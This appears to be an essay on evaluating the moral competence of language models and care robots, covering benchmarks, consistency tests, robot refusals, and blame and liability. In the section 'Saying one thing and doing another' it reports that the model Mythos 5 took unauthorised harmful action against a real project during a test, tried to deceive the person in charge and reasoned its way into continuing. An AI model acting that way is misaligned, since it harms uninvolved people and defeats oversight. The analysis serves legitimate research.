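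The last problem Haas and colleagues raise is pluralism, meaning that norms vary between cultures and between areas of life. No clever question can solve it, and they suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. In some places, for example, a doctor is expected to tell the family about a fatal illness before telling the patient, while in others this would be a serious breach of confidence. A model that gives different advice in the two places may understand both sets of norms, or it may be telling each user what that user seems to want. An examiner could find out which by keeping the place the same and changing only the user's apparent opinion.

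May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The experiments so far are less conclusive.

### Relevant facts in a noisy story

Whoever writes a textbook case has already picked out what matters. The case might begin with a patient refusing treatment. On a real ward, that refusal may be one remark in a long handover that also covers the laundry and a broken lift.

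In *Discerning What Matters*, Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public responded to 12 moral cases from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, said how much each mattered and why, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. No model did worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks. Four models did better than the human responses at identifying the relevant features, and the estimates imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's list to the human one about 58 percent of the time.

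For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the important facts with unimportant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 53 percent of its comparisons with the human list in the first experiment but only about 41 percent in the second. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so they seemed to have more trouble noticing what mattered than reasoning about it.

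The researchers used only the best of several human responses for each case, so the human responses were better than typical ones. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less serious. The new stories were unfamiliar as well as noisy, unlike the old ones, so the experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences. The researchers also had GPT-4o edit the stories, although it was one of the models they were testing and was not among the three that did worse.

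Professional moral philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the raters thought their answers no better than the public's. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps ordinary raters don't recognise when it does. The second possibility is a problem for the whole experiment, since the raters' preferences were its only measure of skill.

### Scoring models against philosophers' lists

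Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations mainly check whether a model's judgments match those of humans. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score the reasoning instead. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and experts in philosophy wrote criteria for each, such as considerations a good analysis should mention and harmful advice it should avoid. Models wrote an analysis of each dilemma, and another AI system decided whether the analysis met each criterion. Even strong models met only about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria.

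In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, replied that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had listed everything worth considering while the models had written essays. A good essay leaves things out. So they gave models the philosophers' task. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of what was in the human lists:

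| Model | Share of human criteria its own list captured | Score for its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers listed. The models' higher count is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly half of their extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers' extra points more often concerned the consequences of the particular case, such as damage to someone's career.

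The last row of the table is also a problem for the optimistic reading. Mistral 7B is a small, old model, yet its list captured slightly more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If a weak model can list the relevant considerations this well, the ability to list them is probably easy to learn from text and is weak evidence of competence. A nurse who can list what matters in the care of confused patients may still forget much of it when deciding what to do for one. The two models differed much more clearly in their essays.

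Zhu and Lazar also object to the original scores because many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Some combined several demands or required one particular line of argument, although the instructions for writing them forbade both. When the researchers had AI models rewrite the 44 percent of criteria that broke this rule, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. But looser criteria will always raise scores, and two of the high-scoring models had written or reviewed the new wording. The revised test also barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

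Their simplest and strongest point is that nobody had philosophers write essays under the same conditions, so we don't know whether 70 percent is a poor score or better than a philosopher would get.

### When the wording changes

A morally unimportant change to a story shouldn't affect what a competent judge notices in it. An examiner can check this without knowing the right answer. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues did so in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), using 1,000 computer-generated cases and eight newer models. They added emotional but unrelated anecdotes, irrelevant details, or an earlier conversation about something else. They then used software to score how similar in meaning each model's list of relevant features was to its list for the original case, with a maximum score of 1.

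The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity between lists stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average. A tiny model that the researchers included as a check did much worse, so the measure can detect at least gross failures.

Kilov and Lazar had both worked on the more pessimistic experiments of 2025. The models had improved greatly since then, which may explain the better result, but the new measure is also more lenient. If a model lists ten features of a patient's case, then lists them again after some distracting chatter, it might leave out only her allergy to penicillin. That omission could kill her, yet the two lists would still be far more alike than lists for two different patients.

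Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, because a model that always gave the same bland list would pass a stability test. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. Suppose 95 percent of competent models would pass and 60 percent of incompetent ones would too. If a model is equally likely to be competent or incompetent before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is competent to only 61 percent, but a failure lowers it to 11 percent.

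A model can also identify the same things and still give a different verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional passages shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Libert and colleagues found much larger shifts when models had to act. They put nine models in simulated jobs that each required one decision. For example, a model monitoring an industrial site had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak before a manager had approved the action. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording and ran each version 100 times.

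Eight of the nine models changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points between two wordings of the same situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most, almost always acting under one wording and almost never under another. Both options were defensible, but the phrasing of a report is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

The same experiment showed that the models were responding to more than wording. As the stakes rose, most either kept to their choice or shifted steadily in one direction. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet recommended it 96 percent of the time when it cost very little and 2 percent of the time when it would take half her monthly pension. A model that responded only to surface features would be unlikely to do that. The models appear to respond to both moral and irrelevant considerations, and how much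 each matters varies by scenario.

### Ranking wrongs

Someone who weighs moral values against each other should be able to rank wrongs, at least roughly. If a nurse thinks that injuring a patient is worse than humiliating him, and that humiliating him is worse than being disloyal to a colleague, she should also think that injuring him is worse than disloyalty. Philosophers and economists call this transitivity. If she thought disloyalty was worse than injuring him, no ranking could fit all three of her judgments.

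In November 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested five models for transitivity. They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and had each model choose the worse of every possible pair. Repeating this at six levels of severity, with each pair in both orders, gave 60 complete sets of choices. In 36 sets, the choices fit a single ranking. In just eight sets, the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong in every pair with at least 90 percent probability.

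These results are better than they look, because seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, but some of it came from the order in which the wrongs were described. When the researchers reversed the two descriptions in each pair, the results changed in 26 of 30 comparisons, either because the ranking was different or because the choices broke the rule in a different way. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the reversal and second from last after it.

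Averaging hid all of this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices, four of the five models had a neat ranking much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom. For three of those four, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the individual sets it combined. A hospital that read only the averages could conclude that a model had stable priorities when they depended on which option came first.

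Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities a model assigned to its first token, so they had to switch off the step-by-step reasoning that current models usually do before answering. Their results therefore describe only answers given without reasoning. Reasoning might make the rankings more stable, or it might only produce better arguments for unstable ones. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic doesn't release the token probabilities.

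### Saying one thing and doing another

All but one of these experiments tested what models say about a case. Kilov and colleagues warn that skill at analysing cases in text doesn't establish competence in practice, and an incident in 2026 shows why.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a computer security task in a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real project outside the test, took harmful action that nobody had authorised, and tried to deceive the person in charge of the project. The attempt failed and caused no real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

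AISI published a closer analysis in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far. In some runs they let it carry on, and it often did. In others they asked it whether carrying on would be harmful, and it often answered yes. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model carried on just as often.

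Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the harmful action in 83 percent of them, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. So the failing was much more specific to Mythos 5 than general to language models, although AISI found that other models also took unauthorised actions of this kind in simulated tests.

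One explanation is that Mythos 5 knew what was right but wasn't motivated by it, like the psychopaths who can recognise moral wrongs without caring about them. Another is that it could recognise the harm when a question drew attention to it, but didn't consider the harm while working on a task. That would be a failure to notice what matters, similar to the one Kilov and colleagues found in noisy stories. In a nurse, the first would be a defect of motivation and the second a defect of competence, and the manager would deal with them very differently.

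The model's written reasoning complicates both explanations. It often concluded that the real target was part of a simulation, which would have made the action harmless. A model in a test could honestly make this mistake, since it has some grounds for thinking that everything around it is part of the test, but this model kept making it after the researchers had told it the truth. AISI found that the model's mistakes always favoured carrying on, and calls this motivated reasoning. Whatever the cause, the model's justifications were a poor guide to what it would do when someone gave it the missing facts.

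If the manager had relied on an interview with Mythos 5, its answers would have expressed disapproval of what it later did.

### Would people pass?

These tests apply ordinary expectations more strictly. The manager already expects a nurse to notice what matters, change his mind for good reasons, and do what he says is right. Researchers check language models for the same abilities, with more cases and better controls. The tests still depend on human moral judgment, because somebody has to decide that a surprise party is relevant to a lie and that the day of the week isn't.

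Tests of language models also let researchers repeat a situation exactly. A manager can't show a nurse the same emergency 100 times with one word changed, because the nurse would remember the first time, but a model can start afresh on every run. Researchers can therefore look for failures that a manager would never think to check for in a nurse, such as a decision that depends on how somebody phrased a report.

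People would fail some of these tests too. Wasson and colleagues note that the order and wording of moral questions affect human answers, as they did when people judged the repairman and the robot in the coal mine. Many nurses who condemn carelessness are sometimes careless themselves. But Wasson and colleagues also cite research in which human moral choices satisfied transitivity under suitable statistical models. It would also be surprising if a competent nurse almost always stopped a leak after reading one report but almost never did after reading a paraphrase of it.

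Almost nobody would be morally competent if the standard were perfect consistency, so a model's failures are most informative when we can compare them with people's on the same test. Few of these studies made that comparison, and it is getting harder to make. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which language models had helped to write as many as 45 percent of the responses to an online survey. Researchers who recruit people online to study human moral reasoning may therefore be measuring language models as well.

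Companies can also train their models on any test that becomes well known. Libert and colleagues worry that training models to score high on their own test could make them follow rigid rules with a list of exceptions, since holding firmly to one choice is the easiest way to look consistent. Such a model would resemble the nurse who had memorised ten thousand cases. To catch it, a hospital would need secret cases, and new ones for the next model.

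## Which human standards should carry over to machines?

Before a hospital tests a robot nurse, it has to decide which human standards the robot should meet. In an example from Malle, a cancer patient begs a robot for more morphine while the doctor can't be reached. The example is useful because a good human nurse would also find it hard to decide what to do.

In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle (2014) discuss a similar case, in which a care robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The robot must keep her pain as low as possible and get a remote supervisor's permission before giving her any medicine. One morning she is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, but the robot can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down. Scheutz and Malle assume that the drug is harmless and that the robot knows this. The robot's duty to relieve her pain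 then conflicts with its duty to get permission first.

They suggest a way out based on Kant's principle that "ought implies can", or that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Getting permission is impossible, so the robot has no duty to get it. They then let the robot drop the ban on giving the drug without permission, but this doesn't follow, because the robot can still obey the ban by leaving the drug where it is. Similarly, a driver who can't renew his licence because the office is closed can still obey the law by not driving.

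A better argument for giving the drug would appeal to the purpose of the rule. If the supervisor's approval is meant to prevent harmful doses, it matters little when a dose is certain to be harmless. But extra morphine is rarely certain to be harmless, and hospitals require approval partly because whoever is at the bedside may misjudge the risk. So the cancer patient's robot should normally withhold the extra dose, look for someone else who can approve it, and do what it can for the patient's pain in the meantime.

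Scheutz and Malle expect a human carer's decision to depend on how severe the pain is, how much empathy she has, whether she is willing to ignore strict orders, and whether she could justify doing so afterwards. A hospital might want only some of these factors to influence a robot's decision.

### Norms for a particular job

A robot can be competent for one job and not for another. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle argues that robots with limited roles will have fewer norms to learn. A robot in a home for the elderly may not know much about how to behave in a kindergarten, but it doesn't need to. A hospital can therefore expect a narrower knowledge of norms from a robot than from a nurse.

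People should expect more of a robot than of a human doing the same job. A tired nurse might forget who is on call after the first doctor, but a robot that handles morphine has no such excuse. The robot also has to recognise when a situation goes beyond its role. If the patient stops asking for pain relief and starts saying that he wants to die, the robot should fetch a person.

Norms also depend on the relationship. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), Reinecke, Earp and their colleagues describe four functions that a relationship may serve: care, exchange, hierarchy and mating. A representative sample of Americans expected a lot of care between siblings, but little hierarchy or keeping count of favours. Such expectations predicted the moral judgments of other people, who thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships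 expected to involve more hierarchy, such as boss and employee, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in those expected to involve more care.

With the begging patient, a robot must weigh care for him against obedience to the doctor, as a human nurse would. But Reinecke and Earp doubt that human norms will transfer neatly to AI. Friends should meet each other's needs, but on most current theories an AI system has no needs. A patient who hates to be a nuisance could therefore call a robot at four in the morning without worrying about disturbing it. Norms of exchange are complicated too, because the company behind the robot may gain from what the patient tells it. Reinecke and Earp explain why the norms for AI might differ from those for humans, but they have not yet shown how. They propose measuring which norms people apply to AI in each role.

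In some cases, people already seem to want stricter limits for robots. In Laakasuo and colleagues' stories, a nurse forced medication on a patient on a doctor's order, and people accepted this less from a robot nurse than from a human one. A doctor's order may therefore justify less when a robot carries it out.

Some philosophers would start from roles instead of adjusting general rules to fit them. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) explore a Confucian approach of this kind as an alternative to theories based on duties or consequences. It suits the morphine case fairly well, because it is easier to say what a good nurse owes this patient than to decide whether Kant or the utilitarians are right. But people can define a role badly, for instance by teaching nurses never to question a doctor.

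### Words, judgments and foresight

The standard for moral vocabulary can be looser. Malle suggests giving a robot a few typical moral words at first and having it treat other moral words as roughly equivalent. He also wants robots to notice when people use moral language. If the patient says that leaving him like this is cruel, he is accusing the robot of doing wrong as well as asking for a drug.

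Hospitals should be stricter about what a robot says about itself. *When Robots Say No* (2025) distinguishes two ways for a robot to refuse to lift an overloaded crate. In an empathic refusal, the robot says that it is worried someone could get hurt. In a constructive refusal, it says that it can't lift the crate safely but could bring a dolly. The constructive refusal is better for the morphine patient, because it offers him help and doesn't depend on whether the robot can worry.

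Machines should need as much evidence as people do before blaming someone, but they don't need to feel outrage. If a doctor doesn't respond to a robot's message, she may be in surgery, or the hospital's network may have failed, so the robot doesn't yet have grounds to report her as negligent.

People also blame each other for what they should and could have prevented, and a robot can often prevent more than a person can. If it can predict when a patient's evening dose will wear off, it could ask the doctor for instructions before she leaves. If it does nothing until the patient begs, its real mistake may have been not asking the doctor six hours earlier.

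### Deciding without self-interest

A human nurse may want the begging to stop, or may fear for her job if she breaks a rule. Malle argues that designers could build robots without such selfish desires, and that these robots would need much less empathy and self-control. Such a robot might not even need norms in the human sense, because its goals would already match what the norms require.

This would prevent some bad decisions, but it wouldn't settle the morphine case, since relieving the patient's pain and protecting his breathing are both unselfish goals. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who discussed the conflict between keeping a promise and averting a serious accident. On this approach, each norm gives the agent a partial reason, so even an unselfish robot would have to judge how relevant and strong each reason is in the situation.

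Malle also expects robots to lack the human need to please others, which would let them refuse immoral orders politely and without fear. He was writing before companies trained language models on people's ratings of their answers. A model trained this way may have no fear of rejection and still give in when a user insists. The patient could then get his morphine by asking often enough. Self-control helps a nurse stick to a sound refusal under pressure. The hospital should hold the robot to the same standard of sticking to sound refusals, and test whether it meets it.

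Empathy is harder to replace. Malle grants that it creates trust, and suggests that a robot could build trust by perceiving people's pain and responding in sympathetic language, as long as it isn't just following a script. The robot should be at least as good as a nurse at noticing pain, and what it notices should affect what it does. It doesn't need to feel anything to call a second doctor. But if it says that it suffers with the patient, he may accept its refusal because he thinks it knows what he is going through. It would be more honest for the robot to say that it can see he is in severe pain and tell him whom it has called.

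### Refusing without weakening the norm

Suppose the patient's son tells the robot to give his father the morphine, and there are two vials in the cupboard. A robot that asks "the small one or the large one?" suggests that it is willing to give the morphine, even if it doesn't intend to.

Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), explain how this can happen. Robots' language software typically asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before doing any moral reasoning. To test the effect on people, they showed 58 Americans a video of the humanoid robot Pepper in a laboratory. In one version, someone asked it to inspect "the computer", and it asked whether to inspect the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, someone asked it to knock the computer over, and it asked which one to knock over.

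Before and after the video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Both ratings rose more among participants who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

But Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request could have caused the change, because nobody saw the robot respond to it in any other way. A follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), found that a more careful reply avoided weakening the norm, which suggests that the robot's words matter. It is still unclear how long such effects last, whether they change what people do, and whether a human asking the same question would have more or less influence. Even so, a robot should take the simple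 precaution of checking whether it would be willing to carry out an order before asking for the details.

People also judge a robot by its tone. Jackson and Williams describe another experiment in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*. People liked a robot less when it refused a fairly innocent request harshly, and thought it wasn't harsh enough when it refused a worse request politely. People expect something similar of human critics, so there is little reason to change the standard for machines.

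Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) go further in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*. They draw on Confucian ethics to argue that a competent robot must be willing to rebuke people who propose to violate shared norms, even if this is impolite, because a rebuke could help them develop morally. Whether it would help depends partly on how shame affects people. Elder (2023) points out in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that much English-language philosophy and psychology treats shame as largely destructive, while Confucian philosophy associates it with moral growth. In either tradition, it would be cruel to rebuke a man for begging in agony, but more appropriate to rebuke a son who offers to falsify the drug record.

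### Blame as a way of teaching

If the robot refuses and the patient spends the night in pain, his son may blame the robot the next morning. Malle thinks blaming it would make sense if it could take the criticism into account in its next decision, because the purpose of blame is to change behaviour. He doesn't think the robot has to feel hurt.

Learning isn't enough, because the robot could learn the wrong lesson. If the son's anger teaches it to give morphine to patients with angry relatives, blame has made the robot worse. Malle partly deals with this by asking for robots that respond to a critic's reasons. That is a much higher standard than adjusting to complaints, and it includes ignoring complaints made without good reason.

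The criticism also has to reach whatever does the learning. A language model may apologise to the son and treat the next patient as before, unless the product stores the lesson or the company retrains the model. If the model won't retain the lesson, he should complain to the hospital or the company. If they act on his complaint, they might improve every robot that runs the same software, a wider effect than blaming one nurse could have. They could also spread a mistake just as widely, so someone should check the lesson first.

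People want more from blame than better behaviour next time. They blame the dead, who can't learn from it. The son may want someone to acknowledge that his father suffered unnecessarily, and an improved robot doesn't give him that. Malle's argument gives a good reason to criticise robots that can learn, but it doesn't show that criticising them can do everything that blaming a person does.

### Punishing robots

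The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* extends Malle's argument to punishment. It discusses Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned of the risk and the commander may never have ordered the attack, so it seems unfair to punish them. Sparrow thinks punishing the machine makes no sense either, because it can't suffer in a way that would move us. If nobody deserves punishment for such a serious wrong, it seems unjust to use the weapon at all.

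The Gradient replies that the machine doesn't need to suffer. Human guilt works partly by correcting errors, and a robot could have a similar "machine guilt". This state would register that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and make the robot revise how it evaluates such acts. We could then disable or destroy the robot to express condemnation. This might not strictly be punishment, because it wouldn't hurt, but the essay argues that it could serve many of the purposes of punishment, such as deterring others and restoring trust.

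The essay also concedes that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Punishing such robots would serve very little purpose. A destroyed robot learns nothing, and engineers could correct the others directly. Punishment could still express condemnation, but the owner would bear the cost. If a court ordered a hospital to scrap a robot that had given a fatal dose, the hospital would lose the price of the robot, a loss the court could have imposed with a fine.

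It makes sense to expect robots to accept correction, but there is no good reason to punish them. Danaher worries that people who can't get satisfaction from punishing a robot will look for a human scapegoat. The robot could also be the scapegoat. A hospital might publicly scrap its robot and keep the manager who decided that one doctor on call was enough.

### Where the blame goes

A hospital that lets a robot make decisions should answer for that choice, even when the decisions go beyond the robot's programming, just as it should if it left a trainee alone on the night shift. Malle suggests, by contrast, that responsibility might shift fully to the robot in such cases.

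Critics fear that blaming machines will let people escape responsibility. One response is to rule that a machine can't be at fault, as American law does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how learning of this rule affects whom people blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases in which a generative AI system had contributed to an accidental harm. In one, a man with a history of kidney problems came to harm after following a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from an AI.

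The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript show what could happen. They had all given the same answer at first, with 15 percent for the AI:

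| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last one's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another kept the proportions between the remaining parties the same. The last gave the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share.

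In 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the share of blame given to the victim, the user or both went up. This figure overstates the shift, because it includes everyone who kept the proportions among the other parties the same. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, blame had still moved towards the victim or the user in 27 percent of answers. Some of these people may just have changed their minds. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a group that answered twice with the AI still on the list.

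Still, the results suggest that telling people not to blame the machine doesn't ensure that they blame the company. In a hospital, they might blame the patient for begging, or blame the nearest nurse. Nguyen and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the second case, where the closest human operator takes too much of the responsibility.

The experiment also forced people to divide a fixed amount of blame, but outside a courtroom, blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent. A family could blame both the robot and the hospital, as long as a separate rule determines who has to pay.

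Such rules already exist for people, since an employer is often liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when several companies or users have been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from any one of them. This wouldn't help when jurors move the AI's blame to the victim alone, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers, because putting more blame on the victim would reduce the compensation itself.

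### Keeping machines out of moral roles

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by never letting a robot decide about morphine. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the reasons researchers give for building machines that reason morally and rejects them all. It rejects, for example, the claim that such machines are inevitable because robots will work in places where lives are at stake. Something can be in a moral situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. An AI called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator makes the decisions.

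Researchers also say that moral reasoning will stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we already prevent machines from causing harm without it, by putting guards on lawnmowers and keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. If the aim is safety, they say, engineers should call their robots safe, since the word "moral" invites people to think that a robot cares about them. They are also unconvinced by the argument that moral robots would win public trust, because people's acceptance of apps that track their phones doesn't make the tracking acceptable.

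Much of the morphine case supports them. Hospitals already use pumps that give patients a small dose when they press a button, then block further doses for a set time. People made the moral decisions when they set the limits. A second doctor on call would also help the patient more than any improvement in the robot's reasoning.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask what a care robot should do when an elderly person wants a fourth glass of wine. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson answer that the robot should use a learned ethical principle to weigh the person's autonomy against the duty to prevent harm. They add that if the doctor has told the robot to contact her when the patient starts drinking heavily, it should do so instead of bringing the wine. This is sensible, but the doctor has then made most of the moral decision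 in advance, which is roughly what van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want.

The argument for keeping moral decisions away from machines is weaker for machines that talk. A pump doesn't have to answer a patient who begs for morphine, but a robot that has chatted with him all evening has to respond somehow. It could lie to him, scold him, or tell him the truth and stay with him, and some of these responses are morally better than others. Even if the hospital denies the robot access to the drug cupboard, the conversation will still raise moral questions. The hospital should therefore give robots as little moral authority as the job allows, and still hold any robot that talks to patients to high standards of honesty and tact.

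The moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose would cover commercial robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". It would miss many of the machines that matter now, because people ask language models for moral advice whether or not their makers claim the models have such skills.

### Whose expectations count

In Robohub, Malle says that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. But a hospital's community includes patients, relatives, nurses and managers, who may disagree about the morphine. One family may want the patient kept comfortable even if that shortens his life, while another may see that as killing him. A child may also grow up to reject what its parents taught it, but people who buy a robot may prefer one that never rejects what it was taught.

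For small matters, it may be enough to find out what most people want. The roboticist AJung Moon has been developing a way to do this for particular groups, using cases such as a delivery robot and a person who both need the same lift. If the robot follows the majority's preference, someone in the minority waits a minute longer. Majority preference is a worse guide to pain relief, because most people who would answer a survey about it aren't in pain.

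Communities can also agree on something unjust. Suppose the staff on a ward take pain less seriously in patients who have been addicted to drugs. A robot that learned from them would do the same and, by their standards, be competent. Reinecke and Earp avoid this problem by treating people's norms as evidence for an ethical judgment that researchers still have to make. They suggest that designers might counteract some of those norms.

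A robot could sometimes use a community's own values to criticise what the community does. If the hospital says it treats all patients equally, the robot could point out that patients with a history of addiction wait twice as long for pain relief. This works only if the community holds a value better than its practice. If it doesn't, the limits have to come from outside, through the law, professional bodies and organisations that represent patients.

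These outside limits matter more for robots than for nurses, because one company's software may run on thousands of wards and affect what people there consider normal. Jackson and Williams leave it to philosophers to decide which norms are desirable, but advise "considerable deliberation" before anyone gives a robot a single moral framework. Patients with a history of addiction should take part in that deliberation, because if the hospital asks only its staff, it will learn whether they are happy with the robot but not what these patients think of it.
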